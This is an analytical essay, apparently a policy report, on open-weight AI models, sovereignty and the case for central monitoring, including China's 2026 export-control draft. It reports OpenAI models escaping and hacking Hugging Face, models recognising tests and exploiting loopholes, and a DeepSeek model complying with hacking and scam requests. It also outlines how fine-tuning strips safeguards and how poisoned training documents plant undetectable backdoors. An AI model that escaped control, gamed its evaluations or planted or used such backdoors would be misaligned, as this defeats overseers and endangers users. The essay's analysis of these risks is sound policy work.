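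One forum also cannot show what the public wants. Its members were already interested in running their own models, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. The researchers had almost no information about who the members were. Hospitals and companies that considered local models and rejected them probably did not post about it there. The comments predate the strongest current open-weight models, so some complaints about performance may be out of date.

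Some of the communities that benefit most would never appear on such a forum. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. In both cases, local control gives people a service that no large provider was offering them.

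### The Hugging Face breach

Eight days before the letter was published, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that later turned out to be the work of OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's account of it is the best evidence for the claim that defenders need models they control.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The hosted models it tried first refused to process the log because it was full of real attack commands. A later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable.

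The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company.

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) notes that his business is built around such models and that he had already spoken out against restricting them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

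Hugging Face is more cautious in its written account than either man. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises security teams to test a capable local model before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

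The attacker's identity supports the letter's case in one respect. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether a hosted or an open-weight model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible, including one it never meant to release. To test the models' hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the usual safety filters. The attacking models therefore had far fewer restrictions than the hosted models the defenders tried first, and keeping their weights private had not contained them.

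But the refusals happened because providers decided badly whom to help, and they can fix that without publishing model weights. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme for security teams. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes a more general remedy, in which a company could prove to the provider that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was examining them. OpenMined thinks the provider could then make a narrow exception to its safeguards. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for this kind of proof.

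Such schemes would help companies that apply in advance, but the provider would still decide who counts as a defender. A small firm that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night may not have applied, and it probably doesn't have eight H200 chips to run GLM-5.2 either. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day, so it was about as well prepared to switch as any company could be.

### AI that a government cannot watch

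For a political activist, the records a hosted model's provider keeps may be more dangerous than the model's refusals. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who is working alone and needs AI to finish planning the next day's protest. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he argues that she cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude because the provider can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. Providers also usually ask for a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments cannot get. If she runs an open-weight model on her laptop, no company receives her plans.

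How much she gains depends on where she lives. An American company would probably ignore a request from the Iranian government but might answer one from a government whose market it wants to stay in. Gladstein cites the transparency reports in which AI companies disclose how they respond to such requests.

Running the model locally does not protect a laptop that the police have seized or infected with spyware, and if her AI assistant searches the web or sends messages, that traffic can still expose her. Gladstein's phrase "with no fear of any information being leaked" therefore overstates the protection. His argument does support the narrower point that a government cannot obtain records from a provider that has none.

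For now, many activists would have to accept much less capable AI in exchange for this privacy. Gladstein describes activists who have used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for their users, to build online museums for political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents. He admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run such agents. In an earlier Journal of Democracy essay, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, he attributes the foundation's enthusiasm to OpenClaw, a free agent program that works with both open models and hosted ones such as Claude. An activist who connects it to Claude controls the agent but still sends her requests to Anthropic.

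### When a state and its residents both want control

Open weights help a country keep its AI running, which is one half of AI sovereignty, but they get in the way of the other half, which is setting its own rules for AI. If a ministry can download a model that Washington cannot switch off, so can a resident, and the ministry cannot switch off the resident's copy.

The letter hides this conflict by using "sovereignty" for institutions, the United States and the economy, as though whatever strengthened one would strengthen the others. Huang, promoting the letter, wrote that open models "enable sovereignty" and that every country would build AI, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Stanley wants AI to increase the power of individuals. The members of r/LocalLLaMA who welcomed unenforceable laws wanted independence from governments,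 including democratic ones.

China is the clearest example of the problem. Its open-weight models have won users worldwide and reduced other countries' dependence on American providers, which benefits the Chinese government. OpenMined explains that China's main rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public within the country. The authorities can monitor and filter those services, but anyone abroad who runs the weights can remove the censorship, as Perplexity did. A resident of China who quietly ran the same weights at home would seem to escape the monitoring too.

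Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese state let Moonshot publish a model as good as Kimi K3. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball thought the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable", though he said he might accept this level of marginal risk. OpenMined cites reports that Beijing, which may have similar doubts, is considering limits on overseas access to its most capable systems.

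Democratic governments face the same conflict. Police investigating a fraud can serve a hosted provider with a warrant for the suspect's conversations. If the suspect used a local model, the police have to find the machine and hope that it kept a record. In the summer of 2026, US officials used a nominally voluntary review process to delay hosted models. OpenMined mentions reports that this pushed some developers towards open weights, because no provider could then be pressured to switch a model off.

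A government can try to keep the independence for itself without extending it to residents. It could run an open-weight model as a national service and log what residents ask, just as a tax office with its own model can log what its clerks ask. The cost of hardware would help, since few households can afford the machines that the largest models need. The government could also license a closed model to run in its own data centres, which would give residents no weights to download.

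For Gladstein's dissident, a national service could be worse than a foreign one. If she moves from ChatGPT to a model that her own government hosts, her country depends less on the United States, but the police no longer need to ask an American company for the plans she discusses with the model. She and the government both want local control, which makes her safer only if the model runs on her own machine.

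## The case for central monitoring: why release that cannot be undone is a security risk

A dissident who runs a model on her own laptop can keep her plans hidden from the police, and so can someone planning to attack a hospital's computers. People who favour central monitoring usually accept that local control has benefits, but they worry that a developer will publish a model that turns out to be dangerous, which neither the developer nor any government could then take back. Even if nearly all users and releases were harmless, one sufficiently dangerous model would still be a serious problem.

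The argument has five steps. Some follow from what it means to publish weights, while others are claims that evidence could overturn.

| Step | True by definition or empirical? |
|---|---|
| A developer may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after publishing it | Empirical |
| Nobody can recall or repair all the copies | True by definition, since whoever holds a copy decides what happens to it |
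| Users can remove or weaken the safeguards | True by definition for filters placed around the model, empirical for safeguards trained into it |
| The developer cannot see misuse as it happens | True by definition for copies on users' own machines, empirical for rented machines, where the hosting company may be watching |
| A mistaken decision to publish is therefore permanent | Follows from the impossibility of recall, though the amount of harm is empirical |

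A release that cannot be undone may still do little harm, so anyone who wants to restrict releases must also show that a published model would add serious harm beyond what people can already do with other tools.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the same risks without recommending a policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report also takes the benefits of open weights seriously, including access, customisation and outside scrutiny. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many researchers and poorer countries can only work with such a model if somebody else publishes one. For models too weak to be dangerous, the report says, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. On this view, openness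 becomes a security problem only above some level of ability, and much of the dispute is about where that level lies.

### Abilities that come to light after release

Developers test their models before release, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

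Providers of hosted models also face uncertain test results, but they have more ways to respond. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The companies responded with stronger protections, including real-time monitoring, according to an update to that year's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). A developer who got the same result and planned to publish the weights could only release them or withhold them.

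Testers also have more to examine in an open-weight model, because other people will change it. Some extra training, or more time to reason, can take a model well past the abilities its developer advertised. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers poorly understand these hidden abilities. They list 16 unsolved problems in training data, resistance to tampering, testing, gradual release and tracing models after release.

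Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tried to make its model dangerous. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Companies may do safety work that they don't write up, and the survey stops in October 2025, well before Kimi K3. But outsiders have little evidence of whether anyone checked these models for hidden dangers.

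A general argument for caution applies in cases like this. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who imagine a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, they write, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the uncertain option look better than it is.

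Supporters of open weights could reply that many unplanned uses have been good, such as when GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in. This is compatible with the safety argument, which depends on one rare unplanned use being harmful enough to outweigh many good ones. Past releases of weaker models provide little evidence about whether that could happen.

### Copies that nobody can call back

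In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded. Taking down the download page would have helped a little, since Bengio and colleagues call such a removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

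Developers can also lose control of hosted models, because the weights can leak. A programmer who blogs as antirez argues that leaks are the real danger, because the most powerful unreleased models are just a few terabytes of data and one person with access and bad intentions could copy them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, which its developer would not have prepared for open release.

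This is a stronger reason for companies to tighten security around their weights than to publish them, since publication gives everyone what a leak might give a few. But the risk of leaks does limit what secrecy can achieve. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but does very little against anyone able to train a model or steal one.

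### How safeguards come off

Anyone who runs a published model can leave out the filters around it. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take more work to remove, but often not much more, because the weights still contain much of the knowledge that the refusals block. Researchers have found that even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens these refusals by accident.

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile training, and they often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of it. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general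 knowledge and fluency.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering has had uneven results so far. It seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science, but does little about general tendencies such as offensive language. One attempt at filtering, in gpt-oss, was ineffective. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even after filtering, a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. A provider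 could watch for that kind of use in a model it hosts, but a developer could not do so once it had published the model.

How well trained-in safeguards hold up is therefore an empirical question, and they may improve, but only up to a limit. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work too burdensome for most people. Published weights would give an attacker little help if removing the safeguards took nearly as much work as training a dangerous model from scratch, but current safeguards are much easier to remove than that.

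Safeguards on hosted models also fail. According to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, skilled attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time. But a provider that monitors use may notice the attempts and fix the weakness. Someone with published weights can practise attacks in private for as long as they like, and may find flaws that other companies' similar hosted models share, which could make those models a little less safe.

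### Misuse without witnesses

Without monitoring, it is also hard to learn from mistakes. When millions of people download a model, nobody fully knows where it went, what they did with it or how they changed it. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study the risks, weigh drawbacks against benefits and find the best place to intervene. A developer may never find out that a model it released is dangerous.

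Open-weight models also tend to pass between several developers, often in different countries. One company may publish a model, a second fine-tune it, and a third merge the result with another model. Any of them could add a hidden harmful behaviour, and after an incident it may be unclear who is responsible.

Researchers are developing tools to trace models through these changes. Some put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights. Others compare two sets of weights to test whether one model was derived from the other. Neither method is ready for wide use. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even perfect tracing would identify only the model, so the police would still have to find the person who used it.

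The missing information is a problem for the safety argument too, because its supporters cannot count attacks that nobody observed. Investigators can find the output of some misuse, such as child sexual abuse material made with modified image models. For most other misuse, a lack of reported cases could mean that it is rare or that nobody was in a position to see it.

### The value of being able to change course

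Economists have long studied irreversible decisions, mainly about the environment and business investment. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 result by Arrow and Fisher that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently once more is known has value. They called this "quasi-option value", and a calculation that treats the decision as a single choice made today omits it.

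Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a harmless model brings a benefit of 10 a year, publishing a dangerous one brings a loss of 100 a year, and there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The expected value of publishing is 95% of 10 minus 5% of 100, which is 4.5 a year, or 9 over two years. If the developer could recall a dangerous model after the first year, the second year would be worth 95% of 10, or 9.5, and the total would rise to 14. Being unable to recall the model therefore lowers the expected value of publishing by 5.

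The developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, but it can delay publishing. Suppose it offers only a hosted version for the first year, learns from this whether the model is dangerous, and publishes the weights in the second year if they are safe. Counting only the benefits of open weights, waiting is worth 9.5 and publishing at once is worth 9, so waiting is the better choice even though publishing at once looked worthwhile.

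The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the chance of danger is 2%, publishing at once is worth 15.6 and waiting is worth 9.8. Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model for 12 days before it published the weights, which is a short time to discover how people might misuse it.

However, antirez notes that open-weight models come out after hosted models of similar ability have been in use for a while, so people may already have had some time to learn about the risks. If people find that a hosted model has a dangerous ability, the developer of the next open-weight model can take that into account. This helps only if the developer pays attention and is willing to hold its model back.

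Refusing to publish can also cause irreversible losses. A hospital that loses access to its hosted model during the waiting year cannot recover the lost time. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to examine models more carefully before publishing them, but it doesn't justify keeping weights private in every case.

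### What Amodei said on 27 July 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He was replying to the many people who took the company's refusal to sign the July letter as opposition to open weights. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

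He then describes two fears. The greater is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He writes that China's government is the most capable of these, but not the only one that concerns him. This danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

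His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the full text on Anthropic's website, the company's chief executive says that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", wherever they come from, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

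Amodei says only that open-weight models are "potentially" more dangerous than hosted ones. He wants tests to decide whether they add risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one possible way to make them safer. He also thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

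He asks for three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

#### The biology example

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagrees with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

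The example is strongest in showing that defending against a new virus takes longer than fixing software. A software company that learns of a flaw can sometimes release a fix within days. Defending against a new virus requires a vaccine, factories to make it and clinics to give it. Even Operation Warp Speed, which was extraordinarily fast, took most of a year to produce an authorised vaccine, and vaccinating most of the population took much longer. If a published model gave attackers this kind of help, giving defenders the same model would not make up for that delay.

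The argument is weak because it assumes that the model's help would be enough. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and society can make those harder to get. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI may also speed up the development of treatments. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but they describe the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain. Amodei is similarly uncertain about his own example, which he offers as a worry and a reason to test models before release.

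### The charge of self-interest

In July, critics including David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was talking about efforts to brand Chinese open-weight models as stolen property, which he argued would also hurt American companies such as Cursor, a programming-tool company that built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

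Joe Lonsdale warned in September that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI promote could create an oligopoly, Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud to back it, but he also co-founded Palantir, which signed the open letter, so he has interests on both sides.

Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal and that he opposes a ban. He adds that testing should apply only to the most capable models and exempt those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this a genuine attempt to meet the objection that only large companies could afford to comply. Amodei's record also gives him some credibility. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* points out that he has warned about his own company's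 models too, and that those warnings helped bring about an American ban on them.

The reply answers only part of the charge. Moonshot and other Chinese developers make the strongest free alternatives to Claude, and the measures Amodei supports on chips and distillation would make it harder for them to keep up. He supports these measures because he fears the Chinese government, and that may justify them, but they would also help Anthropic commercially. Mandatory testing could help Anthropic too if the government set the threshold low enough to include small competitors.

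But an argument can be correct even if a company profits from it, and readers can accept two parts of this case without trusting Anthropic. The signatories of the July letter, many of whom profit from open weights, agree that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Most of the evidence about weak safeguards comes from academic and government researchers, and one of Casper's co-authors works at Hugging Face.

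Trust matters more when only the companies that host models hold the evidence. They can see attempts to misuse their own models, but outsiders usually have to take their word for how serious those attempts were. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason to want independent access to that evidence before a government relies on it to restrict what other companies may publish.

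## How much sovereignty open weights give

Some people agree that nobody can take a downloaded model away from a country, but think the country gains less from this than supporters of local control suppose. The country can't count on getting a better model next year, doesn't fully know what is in the one it has, and probably couldn't build a replacement.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) divides a nation's sovereignty over language models into control and capacity. Control covers who can access, run, inspect and regulate existing models. Capacity is the ability to develop the technology, or to get parts such as chips, data centres and training data from others without becoming one-sidedly dependent on them. The paper concludes that publishing a model helps mainly with control and much less with capacity, even when the developer publishes the training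 data and code along with the weights.

They also warn against equating "open" with "sovereign". South Korea's HyperCLOVA X THINK is a closed model built for sovereignty, and many fully open models have no national purpose.

For a government that has downloaded a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two dimensions work out roughly like this:

| What the government may want | Does the download provide it? | Reason |
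|---|---|---|
| To keep today's model running | Met | Nobody can withdraw the copy, as long as the government has hardware for it |
| To change how the model behaves | Met | Fine-tuning needs nobody's consent |
| To regulate the model's use at home | Partly met | The government controls its own copies but not its residents' |
| To know what is in the model | Partly met | Testers can examine the weights but cannot rule out hidden behaviour |
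| To have next year's model | Unmet | Somebody else decides whether to publish it |
| To build the next model | Unmet | Weights come without the expertise, the computing power and usually the data |
| To buy chips without a one-sided dependency | Unmet | A model file has no effect on who makes chips |

The top two rows are the ones that mattered in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The unmet requirements are harder and more expensive to satisfy. Zingg and colleagues write that finding a model is often the easiest part, and that most of the difficulty now lies in getting energy, computing power, data centres and people who know how to use them.

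### National models on foreign foundations

Many national AI models are built on existing open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) gives figures from an index that Chavez co-wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index covers government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. As of January 2026 it listed 139 projects, 50 of them for language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and four do both, so 23 rely at least partly on weights that another organisation trained.

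Some of the 23 use several base models, so there are 36 uses in total. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for three. American companies therefore supply the base model in nearly two-thirds of these uses. The national models of Greece, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Chile all build on Llama.

National projects have only recently begun building on Chinese models such as Qwen. Before 2025, only one project, in Singapore, used Qwen. Four more began using it in 2025, one each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one was in Uganda and one was in the United Arab Emirates, whose flagship reasoning model, K2-Think, builds on Qwen 2.5. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically would only swap one dependency for another.

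This dependency is milder than relying on a hosted model. Greece can keep its model whatever Meta does, and it could build the next one on a different base. Singapore has already switched. Zingg and colleagues list a version of its SEA-LION model that was made by further training Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and its national programme has since built a model on Qwen. But a project that switches has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new base, and it can choose only among the few companies that publish strong weights.

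Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, set a much stricter standard. They draw a model's history as a graph in which each point is a file, such as a collection of text or a set of weights, and each arrow is a computation that turns some files into others. Suppose that pre-training turns a text collection C1 into weights M1, and that fine-tuning then combines M1 with a set of examples S1 to produce M2:

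{C1} → {M1}

{M1, S1} → {M2}

A fine-tuned model is "fully open and sovereign" only if its pretraining text, base model, fine-tuning data and the recipes for both training stages are all public and have no proprietary dependencies. A model built on Qwen doesn't meet this standard, because Alibaba has published neither Qwen's pretraining text nor the recipe. Llama, Gemma and Mistral's main models fall short for the same reason, as does any national model built on them.

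The researchers, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, then tried to meet their own standard. They trained a set of models from scratch only to rank search results by relevance, and these were competitive with models that other teams had built on open weights. They did most of the work on a few chips. This is encouraging for governments that need narrow tools, but it is little evidence of whether a small country could build a rival to K3.1 Pro. The team isn't attempting general reasoning or programming, and expects that its first full search systems may still need a proprietary model to coordinate them.

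The definition covers only whether anyone could rebuild a model from public sources, which is narrower than sovereignty. A country could have every file and recipe on the graph and still lack the chips to run the computations. South Korea's closed model would not meet the definition, even though a Korean company controls it. Lin and colleagues admit that the tracing has to stop somewhere, and they accept a widely used set of search examples that Microsoft made. Still, a government could use the graph to list what it would have to replace if a supplier stopped publishing.

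### What comes with the weights

A country that builds on a foreign model also inherits whatever the developer put into it, on purpose or not. Some of this is easy to find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to CNAS (2026), they found serious security weaknesses and deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In testing, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

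The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June suspension and has an interest in the popularity of American models. But because the weights are open, anyone who has them can repeat its tests. The weak refusals should worry a police force more than a ministry, which can put its own filters around the model. The ideological slant is a bigger problem for a ministry, especially one that wants to use the model in schools. Perplexity trained some of the censorship out of DeepSeek's R1, but outsiders can only correct what they notice.

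Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. Zingg and colleagues describe how somebody could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The attacker adds to the training data a few documents that link the trigger to the behaviour. The model works normally in tests but might, for example, write code with a security hole when the trigger appears. An attacker can disguise the documents, and theoretical work has proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to people who have the full weights. Investigators who found a backdoor might not be able to tell whether the developer planted it or accidentally collected the documents from a website that somebody else had poisoned.

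Even if a developer publishes a large model's training data, nobody can confirm that the published weights came from it. Users can rebuild open-source software from its code and check that the result exactly matches the published version. This check doesn't work for large models because training one twice on the same data gives different weights. Researchers have a method for verifying training that works on models with about a billion weights, but Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion.

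A backdoor may be hard to remove even after someone finds it. Further training doesn't reliably remove it and sometimes teaches the model to hide it better. According to Zingg and colleagues, the only way to be certain it is gone is to retrain the model from scratch. A government that downloaded a model because it couldn't train one would be unable to do this.

*谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, is more optimistic. It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let many more research institutes and governments check models for themselves. This is right about faults that testers know to look for, such as the weak refusals in DeepSeek's model, but less convincing about a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

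This research shows that users have to trust a model's developer, but not that Qwen or DeepSeek contains a backdoor. Users of a hosted model have to trust its provider even more, because the provider could serve a different model from the one it advertises. A downloaded model that a ministry keeps off the internet can't send documents to anyone, though it could still write insecure code.

### Who will publish the next model

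A few companies decide whether to release next year's open-weight models, and some are becoming less willing to do so. Chavez reports that Meta, whose Llama is the most common foundation for national models, judged its newer Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Supporters of central monitoring ask for this kind of caution, and it leaves the national projects that relied on Llama without a successor to it.

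In China, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) mentions reports of a January dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about income from hosted access.

Companies that publish their weights do so for reasons that could weaken. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that publishing weights made the company famous and brought in business, and that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". (An API lets customers' software send requests to a hosted model.) The second reason becomes weaker once foreign customers trust Z.ai enough to use its hosted service.

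The Chinese government supports open weights partly to help China catch up. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights helps make up for the lack of computing power, because developers worldwide improve the models for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to them. If China catches up, it will need this help less.

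The Chinese government also values open weights for China's sovereignty. Chinese legal scholars share the European worry about foreign-hosted models. With the weights, the government, banks and armed forces can run models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. This is a reason for Chinese companies to give weights to Chinese institutions, but not necessarily to anyone else.

### China's policy turn in 2026

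Chinese scholars and officials spent much of 2026 discussing how to limit open weights without giving them up. In May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers of basic models would file with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help make biological or chemical weapons.

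On 7 July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the proposals also included closer oversight of foreign takeovers and could become part of China's catalogue of controlled exports.

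In the same weeks, China was offering its models to the world. On 17 July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members and promised to help developing countries get access to AI. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that observers had been predicting a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, yet open releases had continued. Cheung and Wang wrote the same month that "tiered governance" was still a discussion among scholars and in official media, though Yuyuan Tantian was by then explaining the idea to ordinary readers.

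#### The draft of 16 October

The draft came two months later, on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, for which exporters would need a licence.

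According to Yuyuan Tantian's commentary, the draft would bar companies from exporting a model trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive national data. A model trained on "important data", the category below it, would need a licence whatever its size. AI agents above a certain performance would be restricted, and banned if their main use is in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft also has numerical thresholds, including more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion weights, and ability among the world's top ten. It is unclear from the commentary whether a model has to pass one of these or all of them.

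The ministries' list would also ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI that helps people find software flaws. The commerce ministry said that hostile groups could use such tools against infrastructure, and that AI must stay under human control. Some of Beijing's reasons are similar to Dario Amodei's reasons for worrying about open weights.

For a foreign government, the most important part of the draft is how it treats different kinds of access to a restricted model. The ministry explained this in answers to reporters, which Wallstreetcn published in full in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

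| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Can the developer end access later? |
|---|---|---|
| Over the internet, through an API, website or app | Outside the controls | Yes |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing | Yes |
| As published weights | Automatic licence or similar easing | No |
| Installed on a foreign customer's own machines | Licence required | Depends on the contract |

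*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes letting people use a service from letting the underlying technology leave the country. A restricted model would be most freely available as a service, which the developer or the Chinese government can switch off.

However, foreigners may still get more than this revocable form. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source, and that companies could publish AI technology almost as soon as they report it. Oddly, a Chinese company would have to apply for a licence to install a restricted model in one foreign ministry, but would get one automatically to publish the same weights to the whole world. In this respect the draft is much milder than Chen's proposal, which would have put frontier models through a security assessment first.

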